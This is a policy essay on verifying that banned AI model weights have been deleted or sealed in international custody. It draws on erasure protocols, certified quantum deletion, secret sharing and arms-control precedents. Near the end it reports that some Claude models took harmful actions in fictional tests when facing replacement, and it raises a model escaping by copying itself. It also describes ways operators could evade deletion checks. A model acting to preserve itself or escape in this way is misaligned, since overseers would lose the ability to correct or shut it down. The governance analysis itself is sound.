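Amodo Design used a more recent method, described in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024). The method does not assume that the device is completely isolated. The verifier asks for random blocks in quick succession and times each answer, so a device that has to fetch the answer from a distant accomplice replies too late.

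In a data centre, though, the server being tested could get help from the one next to it. Amodo Design's calculations allow one millisecond for a reply, which is long enough for a signal to reach a computer 100 kilometres away and return. Cankaya estimates that fetching data from a neighbouring server adds a delay of only one or two millionths of a second, and knows of no demonstration that an outside timer can detect it. Until someone demonstrates this, inspectors would have to disconnect the machines from one another or wipe them all at the same time, because the operator could otherwise move the weights to a machine they had already checked.

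Even a perfect run of the protocol doesn't show that the old data is unrecoverable. Bursuc and colleagues distinguish their protocol from tools that erase data beyond forensic recovery. Solid-state drives are a particular problem because their spare memory is typically at least 7% of their reported capacity. On a petabyte store, that is 70 terabytes, enough for 35 copies of the model, and a capable state could rewrite the drives' internal software to use it. For a treaty, it would be safer to shred the drives and use these protocols only for chip memory, which owners would want to reuse.

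### Every copy on the list

Once inspectors can clear one device, clearing a list of them is mostly a matter of organisation. They would match each file to its registered hash, wipe or shred the device, and seal it until they had dealt with the rest. A company serving the model on 100,000 H100s would have about 3,000 running copies, plus the backups and checkpoints described in the previous section.

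Access logs can show whether the list is missing something. If a log records that an engineer copied the weights to a test server in March, and the test server isn't on the list, the inspectors know to check that server next. But the owner writes the log and can edit it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting taps like those in Cankaya's design on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The resulting record would be much harder to falsify, and an unexplained transfer of two terabytes would stand out in it.

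Such a system would be most valuable if inspectors installed it before training started and searched everyone who left the building. They would then have a continuous record from the model's first day, and fairly good grounds for believing that no copy had got out. But no existing model has such a record, and the system can't cover undeclared computers. For existing models, inspectors could certify only that all *declared* copies were gone, as the OPCW does for chemical weapons.

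### Two histories that look the same

Inspecting a government's servers cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of a model's weights. Suppose two governments delete all the copies on their servers under inspection. One has no other copies, but an official in the other copied the weights to a portable drive a year earlier and put it in a safe. Because the drive is not part of the inspection, the servers in both countries return the same responses to inspectors. No protocol or amount of computing power can distinguish the two cases from those responses.

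Copying an ordinary file leaves no mark on the original for inspectors to find. Broadbent and Islam (2019) make the same point about encrypted files in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*. Returning an encrypted file, unlike returning a locked safe, doesn't show that the holder has given up its contents, because "a copy of the ciphertext is just as good as the original".

Specialists in data protection treat weights similarly. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a response to European guidelines on anonymous data, classes shared weights as a release that nobody can withdraw, even when the developer has given them to only one known partner.

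### Deletion that physics can certify

Unlike ordinary data, an unknown quantum state cannot be copied. Broadbent and Islam use this to build a form of encryption in which the recipient of a message can prove that he has deleted it.

The sender stores random bits in single particles, such as photons, using one of two encodings for each. Measuring a particle in the wrong encoding gives a random result and destroys the original bit. Bits in encoding A make up a mask that hides the message, and bits in encoding B serve as a check. The recipient doesn't know which particles use which encoding. To delete the message, he measures every particle in encoding B and reports the results. If the check bits are right, he must have measured the mask in the wrong encoding and destroyed it. If he had measured everything in encoding A to save the mask, he would have had to guess the check bits, and his chance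 of guessing 100 correctly would be about one in 10³⁰. After an honest deletion, the message stays hidden from him even if he later learns the key.

The full scheme also corrects for faulty equipment, and the two sides need only prepare and measure single particles, which is possible today. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) extends the scheme to public-key encryption and to senders who have only ordinary communication lines. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) describes related schemes for encryption that lets a computer work on data without decrypting it.

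None of this helps with weights that already exist. The proof applies to a recipient who was sent a locked message and doesn't have the key until after the deletion. A state that trained a model is in the position of the sender, who knew the message all along. Broadbent and Islam note that someone who held both the locked message and the key could read the message and still produce a convincing certificate. Anyone who has run a model in the ordinary way has had its weights unlocked in a computer's memory and could have copied them then. The size of the weights is a lesser obstacle, because the quantum part could protect a short key to an ordinary encrypted file.

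### Signs of a hidden copy

Without a proof, governments would have to rely on the chance that someone or something gives the copy away. Suppose they think there is a probability *p* that a state has kept one, and that their investigation would find it with probability *d*. If the investigation finds nothing, the probability falls to

*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*).

With *p* at 30% and *d* at 50%, the result is about 18%. Three independent investigations of the same quality would lower it to 5%. To get it below 1%, the governments would need a combined detection chance of nearly 98%, which seems far from achievable when what they have to detect is a drive in a safe.

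People are the best source, because they may remember a copy that no log recorded. Inspectors could ask everyone who had access to the weights whether they had copied them or seen anybody else do so. But one person can copy a file alone, and the personnel methods that Baker and colleagues recommend are meant for projects that use thousands of chips and need many staff. If each person has a 1% chance of talking each year, as assumed earlier, a secret shared by ten people has a 63% chance of coming out within ten years, and one shared by two people has an 18% chance.

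A state that uses its copy of the weights is easier to catch than one that only stores it. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography, that cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the expected gain. A state that runs a forbidden model risks detection every day and has to escape it every time. A state that only stores the copy for an emergency takes almost no risk, so the penalty would have to be enormous to deter it.

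On declared chips, detection depends on the kind of monitoring. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a coil around a chip's power cable to record its current for 23.4 hours. A program that had learned what permitted work looks like flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, even when Kimpson tried to disguise it in five ways. But because the permitted work included running models, a forbidden model answering questions would look normal. The method can also fail without warning if the operator trains a model while the program is learning.

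Cankaya's system of repeating randomly chosen calculations could detect the forbidden model, because different weights give different numbers. If the system worked as designed, a state would have to run its hidden copy on undeclared chips.

### What it takes to run one

Whether chip controls can replace deletion depends on how much hardware a hidden copy needs. Sixteen of Nvidia's H200s could hold the example model without exceeding the MIRI draft's limit on speed. But the definition in Scher and colleagues' paper also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total for 16 H100s, so a state would have to declare the H200s.

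Compression gets around the memory test, however:

| Weights in the model | Bits per weight | Size | H100s needed to hold it | Above the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 16 | 2,000 GB | 25 | Yes |
| 1 trillion | 8 | 1,000 GB | 13 | No |
| 1 trillion | 4 | 500 GB | 7 | No |
| 2 trillion | 4 | 1,000 GB | 13 | No |
| 3 trillion | 4 | 1,500 GB | 19 | Yes |

The model also needs some memory for the text it is working on, so at most about two trillion weights would fit comfortably. The leading American companies don't publish the sizes of their models, and some may be larger. Still, a single eight-chip server could run the trillion-weight model at four bits, with 140 gigabytes left free.

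A lower limit would not help for long. In 2025 Apple sold a desktop computer whose graphics processor could use 512 gigabytes of memory, and enthusiasts linked two of these computers to run Kimi K2, an open model with a trillion weights. An ordinary server with a terabyte of memory and no AI chips can also run such a model, at a few words a second or faster.

Chip controls limit how much work a hidden copy can do. At 40% of top speed, 16 H100s could produce at most 3,200 tokens a second from a model that uses all its trillion weights for each token. That would support 64 agents writing 50 tokens a second each, whereas a site with 100,000 H100s could support 400,000. The difference is decisive if the danger comes from scale, such as a state automating most of its AI research or running cyberattacks on thousands of targets at once. It matters much less if the danger is the model explaining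 to one person how to make a pathogen.

### Is this any worse than chemical weapons?

Chemical disarmament suggests that deleting weights can be worthwhile even if deletion can't be proved complete. The OPCW has never shown that all its members declared everything, and Syria's declaration was incomplete. Members still destroyed tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical agent. Armies that had planned and trained to use those weapons stopped doing so, and any government that kept some had to hide them from its own officials as well as from inspectors.

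Deleting a model would have similar benefits. The company could no longer sell access to it, most of its engineers could no longer improve it, and a state that had kept a copy could use it only in secret. The copy would also become outdated. The MIRI draft assumes that the computation needed to match a given model falls by a factor of three each year, so after three years developers could match the old model with 1/27 of the original computation.

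This is a good argument for attempting deletion, but it is weaker for weights than for sarin because weights can be copied quickly. A government that hides 1% of its nerve agent needs a factory to rebuild the rest of its arsenal, whereas one that hides a single copy of a model out of 3,000 still has the whole model. Destroying 99.9% of the copies therefore achieves very little if the state still has its data centres. Reading two terabytes of weights from a fast portable drive takes about 17 minutes. If each group of servers then passed the weights on to another over a line of 400 gigabits a second, the number of copies would double every 40 seconds, and 12 doublings would restore all 3,000 in eight minutes.

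A hidden copy of a model is also much harder to find than a nerve agent. Laboratories can detect the traces that nerve agents leave, as they did in Syria, but an encrypted drive leaves none. Even an inspector holding the drive couldn't tell whether it contained a model, photographs or random data.

The argument about ageing is only partly right. Impure sarin can spoil within months, but weights don't degrade as long as somebody moves them to a new drive every few years. They lose value only if other people learn to build something as good. The MIRI draft restricts research to prevent that, so the better the restrictions worked, the longer a hidden copy would keep its advantage. If they failed, the copy would lose value because everyone could easily reproduce its abilities, which would also be a failure for the treaty.

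Retraining limits the value of deletion from the other side. A state that had honestly deleted everything could still train the model again if it kept the data, the code and enough chips. The table shows how long that would take for the 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP training run from the first section, which is also roughly how much time a hidden copy would save:

| Chips available | With today's methods | After three years of threefold progress | After three years of tenfold progress |
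|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 26 days | 1 day | 38 minutes |
| 1,000 H100s | 7 years | 3 months | 2.6 days |
| 16 H100s | 450 years | 17 years | 5 months |

Deletion delays a great power with intact data centres by a month at most, since it can replace the model by retraining. If it secretly keeps a copy, its rivals lose no more than that month. A small group with one rack of chips can realistically have the model only by stealing or keeping a copy. A duty to delete would therefore be most effective against small groups, provided that the weights had never leaked. It would usefully delay a state only if the treaty also removed or disabled most of the state's chips. A hidden copy would then save the state years of retraining, but the state would have little hardware to run it on.

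## Sealed international custody of weights

A treaty could let a state lock a prohibited model away instead of erasing it. The owner would place one encrypted copy in a vault that several governments guard together, then delete every other copy. Nobody could run the model again unless enough of those governments agreed.

Sealed custody might make hidden copies less common. A government that suspects the ban is a mistake, or that a rival is cheating, has a strong motive to keep a secret copy as insurance, and a sealed copy would give it some of that insurance lawfully. The owner still has to delete every copy outside the vault, and inspectors still can't prove that it has.

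### From the owner's servers to the vault

Inspectors would first confirm that they had the right model by comparing the file's hash with the registered one and asking the model test questions. The owner would deliver the weights on encrypted drives, not over a network. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) similarly requires encrypted physical media for large transfers out of a "weight enclave", an isolated network within a single building.

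A computer in the vault would then encrypt the weights again with a new key of 256 random bits. An owner who chose the key could remember it, so each government would supply its own secret string of random bits. The computer would combine two strings by writing a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they match. If the United States supplied 1011 and China supplied 0110, the result would be 1101. As long as one government's bits are random and secret, no other government can predict the key.

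The computer that encrypts the weights handles both the key and the unencrypted weights, so a hidden transmitter inside it would defeat the arrangement. Inspectors could buy several identical machines from ordinary shops, choose one at random, and let each side take the others apart. The chosen computer would divide the key into shares for different governments, and inspectors could shred it afterwards. They would seal the drives holding the encrypted weights in a vault, under cameras and guards from more than one country. To release the model, the governments would have to hold a vote and then combine enough shares.

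Parts of this already exist as proposals. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, describes hardware that locks a newly trained model with two keys, one from its owner and one from the inspecting state. Neither can read the weights until tests in a neutral data centre are complete. The inspecting state hands over its key if the model passes. A dispute that is never settled would leave the owner without the model it paid to train.

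In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe a similar idea, which they call model locking. AI chips would encrypt the weights during training, and an international body would issue the key, perhaps only after several parties jointly approved. They cite an estimate that the hardware needs one to five years of research, and concede that locking would not stop a developer from misusing the model internally.

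Both schemes are designed for models awaiting approval, and neither describes long-term storage of banned models. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also concerns sharing. It describes an international project that would train a model and could pass the weights to licensed bodies in member countries. Belfield compares this to President Eisenhower's 1950s proposal for an international bank of fissile material.

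| Step | Already proposed for AI models? | What would have to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the model | Yes | Nothing new |
| Encrypt it in a jointly checked building | Yes, for tests before release | Rules for indefinite storage |
| Create a key that no state knows | Partly, with one key from each side | Standard cryptography |
| Divide the key among states | In outline | Secret sharing |
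| Seal and watch the storage | Yes, for data centres | Practice from nuclear inspections |
| Release by vote | In outline | The voting rule, and a separate rule for destruction |

Locking a model during training has a major advantage over locking it later, because if the hardware works, the owner never has an unlocked copy outside the monitored site.

### Any two of three

Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, published the standard method for dividing a key in 1979. It uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, whereas one point doesn't. Suppose the key is 7. The computer picks a random slope, say 5, which gives the line

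y = 7 + 5x,

and hands each of three holders one point on it:

| Holder | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 12 |
| China | 2 | 17 |
| Switzerland | 3 | 22 |

The key is the value of y where x is zero. If the United States and Switzerland combine their points, they get a slope of (22 − 12) ÷ (3 − 1) = 5 and a key of 12 − 5 = 7. Any other pair gets the same answer. With only its own point, (2, 17), China can't determine the slope or the key. Real systems use numbers of about 78 digits and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, so that a single share reveals nothing about the key. If the treaty requires three holders, the computer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

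The choice of rule trades off the risk of theft against the risk of loss. In the table, each share has an assumed 5% chance of being stolen and 5% chance of being lost over the life of the vault, independently of the other shares.

| Shares needed | Who can block a release | Chance that thieves get enough shares | Chance that the key is lost for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | Any two holders | 0.7% | 0.7% |
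| 3 of 3 | Any one holder | 0.01% | 14% |
| 3 of 5 | Any three holders | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 of 7 | Any three holders | Under 0.001% | 0.4% |

Requiring three of five holders looks like the best compromise, but governments don't act independently of one another. If three of the five holders were American allies, China would have no real protection. The treaty could meet this objection by encrypting the model twice, once with a key that needs both the American and Chinese shares, and once with a key that needs shares from three of five other countries. Each great power would then have a veto, but either could also make the model permanently inaccessible by losing its share. Harack and colleagues warn of the same problem with chip licences. If all five keys are necessary, destroying one of the five sites where they are kept prevents every future licence.

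That weakness can also be useful. A government whose share is indispensable can destroy that share and know that nobody will ever open the vault's copy, without having to trust other governments' promises. Each great power could therefore effectively delete at least that copy on its own.

Holders can also replace their shares without changing the key. A new line with a slope of 2 still gives 7 at zero, but the shares become 9, 11 and 13. An old American share of 12 combined with a new Chinese share of 11 gives 13 instead of 7. Replacing the shares would help if a thief had taken one, but not if two holders had secretly kept their old ones.

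The internet already relies on similar custody for the master key that protects the system for turning website names into numerical addresses. Its operators can use the key only when at least three of seven trusted people attend a filmed ceremony. In February 2020 they postponed a ceremony for several days because a safe wouldn't open. A vault for weights would need spare equipment and a procedure for ordinary failures, because governments might otherwise mistake a jammed lock for sabotage.

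### A data centre under joint control

In the Oxford design, two rival governments would build, check and guard a data centre together, preferably in a third country. Nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. Inspectors would compare the building and its equipment with the agreed plans, and sensors would then monitor for tampering without recording the computations. Harack and colleagues think construction could start immediately, though they say some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution. They think the future of AI verification depends heavily on whether such a site is feasible.

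*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) explains why ordinary commercial security would not be enough. Confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips, hides data even from the operator of the machine processing it. It is probably adequate for commercial models, but its designers did not intend it to withstand attacks by the United States or China.

A vault that only stores weights avoids most of these difficulties. The drives can stay unplugged in a safe, with no AI chips in the building. A thief would get encrypted files and would still need the key shares held in several capitals to decrypt them.

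Each side might also reserve the right to wipe or destroy the memory in a joint data centre if it feared an attack. In a vault, that right would protect against theft but let either side erase evidence. Keeping encrypted duplicates in several countries would solve this problem. Harack and colleagues suggest several neutral sites for a different reason, which is to stop any one host from extracting concessions by threatening to shut down its site.

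### Studying a sealed model

Custody becomes much riskier when the model is used, because a computer has to decrypt the weights to run them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) proposes a secure weight module, which would hold the weights and the processor in one tamper-resistant case and accept only a few commands, such as a request to answer a question. Experts from industry, government and civil society ranked it eighth in importance among possible AI security projects.

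Gekker and colleagues think that such modules could support international verification, but that a complete one is probably several years from production. Estimates for the tamper resistance alone range from 18 months to four years. Nobody has settled who should hold the keys. The chip maker usually holds them for today's equivalents, and China would be very unlikely to accept Nvidia in that role. Even a perfect module would not fully protect a model, because anyone who collects enough of the model's answers can train an imitation.

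The most secure device, a module that only returns a model's outputs, would prevent some of the most useful research. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations, which the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* lists among the activities that need direct access to weights. They would have to work inside the vault on a decrypted copy, and inspectors would have to search them as they left. They couldn't memorise a trillion weights, but they might remember how the model was built. Harack and colleagues consider banning people who inspect sensitive systems from working for governments or leading AI companies for several years.

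*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a milder form of custody that splits the model. The owner would keep most of the weights, while an internationally monitored data centre would keep a small but crucial part, such as one layer, and run that part of every calculation. The owner could use the model every day, but only while the international site cooperated. This is better suited to a model that a treaty restricts than to one it bans. It is fragile, because a developer who had the other layers could probably retrain the missing one for much less than it cost to train the whole model.

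### Seals and North Korea

International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors have long used a seal made of a small metal capsule that closes over the ends of a wire threaded through a lock or lid. Inspectors photograph the unique scratches on the capsule's inner surfaces before using it. Later they cut the wire, take the capsule back to Vienna and compare the scratches with the photographs. Newer seals use optical fibre or electronics that record when somebody opened them. All of these seals reveal a break-in but don't prevent one, because anyone can remove them with a pair of pliers.

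North Korea showed in December 2002 that seals and cameras can reveal a breach without preventing it. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it had stopped its reactor at Yongbyon and left about 8,000 spent fuel rods in a pond under IAEA seals and cameras. The rods contained perhaps 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium. After the agreement collapsed, North Korea cut the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors by the end of the month. The IAEA knew almost immediately, but nobody stopped North Korea from extracting plutonium from the rods the following year.

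The seals worked as intended and gave other governments some warning, because extracting the plutonium took months. Unencrypted weights would allow almost no warning, because a host government that stormed a vault could copy the model in less than half an hour. Dividing the key therefore matters far more than sealing the safe, and no host country should have enough shares to reconstruct the key.

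Custody can also fail without any decision to break the rules. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the IAEA had nearly 200 tonnes of the high explosive HMX under seal at the Al Qaqaa complex. After the government fell, the guards left and the explosive disappeared. The Soviet Union, which kept one of the world's two official smallpox collections, collapsed in 1991. A vault meant to last decades should be able to survive the collapse of its host and of at least one key holder.

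### Smallpox and the deadline that kept moving

The smallpox collections are the closest precedent for keeping something that most governments would like to see destroyed. After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, other laboratories destroyed their samples or sent them to the two authorised sites. One is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta, and the other is now at VECTOR, a Russian laboratory in Siberia.

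According to The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox*, the smallpox stocks were first due for destruction in 1993. The United States and other developed countries wanted more research in case the disease returned, and the date passed. The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's members vote, set another date in 1996 and later postponed it. The Assembly's *Smallpox eradication* (2002) authorised "further, temporary, retention". In 2011 the United States and Russia asked for another five years, Iran led the opposition, and the Assembly gave them three, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, U.S. Get to Keep Smallpox Stocks* (2011). The Assembly again endorsed keeping the virus in 2024, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

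There were respectable reasons for the delays. Scientists used the live virus to test tecovirimat, the first drug approved against smallpox, and no outbreak has come from either repository since 1980. WHO inspects both every two years, and its *Biosafety inspection reports* list visits to VECTOR in November 2025 and to Atlanta in April and May 2026. But WHO can only inspect the stocks, while the United States and Russia control them. The temporary exception has lasted 33 years beyond the first deadline, mainly because those two countries did not want to destroy the virus.

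The arrangement also did not establish that the official samples were the only ones. In 2014, workers clearing a storeroom in Maryland found forgotten vials from the 1950s, and tests found live virus in two of them. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, said after defecting that the Soviet Union had secretly produced smallpox as a weapon while it was an official custodian. Weights are easier to hide than vials, although *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the size of the largest models may make unauthorised copying somewhat easier to detect.

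Destroying the official smallpox stocks would no longer make the virus unobtainable. In 2017, Canadian researchers announced that they had rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from DNA they had ordered by post for about $100,000. Retraining is the equivalent for AI, and as its cost falls, sealing or deleting a model's weights becomes less important.

### Models that companies already keep

Some developers preserve old weights for reasons unrelated to arms control. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep, for at least as long as it exists, the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company.

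Retiring a model can affect users who value it and researchers who want to compare old models with new ones. Anthropic also worries about safety, because some Claude models took harmful actions in tests with fictional scenarios when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Its most speculative concern is that models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

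Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, accepts the research and welfare arguments but rejects the shutdown argument, arguing that people should not build an AI system they then have to placate. The more serious objection is that testing can miss dangerous abilities. If a released model turned out to be good at designing biological weapons, keeping its weights could be reckless, since somebody might steal them or the model might escape by copying itself elsewhere. A reader suggested moving such a model to an isolated site where researchers could study it until a fixed deletion date.

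A treaty that required deletion would force Anthropic to break its promise to preserve model weights, while custody would let the company keep most of that promise. The promise can't substitute for custody, because Anthropic holds both the weights and the keys.

### Whether to keep or delete

The best argument for custody is that people will make mistakes about which models to ban. Miotti's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would prohibit dozens of existing models, most of them probably harmless. A deleted model can be recovered only by retraining it, which for the example model would take 2.6 million chip-days and cost about $125 million at $2 an hour for each H100. A state that had given up its chips couldn't retrain the model, so it would value a sealed copy much more than a state that had plenty of chips and could.

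Custody would also preserve the original weights, which are the best proof of an illegal training run and which inspectors might need to recognise altered copies.

Sealed weights would be a poor deposit for guaranteeing good behaviour. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers whether the United States could place money or chips with a third party and forfeit them if it broke a promise. The three difficulties it identifies are when to return the deposit, how large it should be, and how to stop a powerful depositor from taking it back by force. Weights have a further problem because, unlike chips, they can be copied, so a state that has kept a secret copy of a model loses nothing when it forfeits the sealed one.

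Theft is the most obvious argument for deletion. If a vault has a 1% chance of being compromised each year, the risk over 33 years, the time smallpox has outlived its first deadline, is

1 − 0.99³³ ≈ 28%.

A divided key should keep the yearly risk well below 1% while the vault stays shut, but every research session would raise that risk. Political pressure may be the greater danger. Governments would most want to reopen the vault in a crisis, perhaps after discovering that a rival had cheated, when they would be least likely to vote carefully.

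Deletion seems clearly better than custody for a model that could cause a catastrophe in a single use, such as one that reliably guides amateurs in making a pathogen. Custody makes more sense for models whose danger depends on running them at scale, or where governments honestly disagree about the risk. Even then, the treaty should set a date on which the holders destroy their shares unless a large majority votes to continue. Disagreement would then lead to deletion, whereas the smallpox virus survived whenever governments failed to agree on destroying it.
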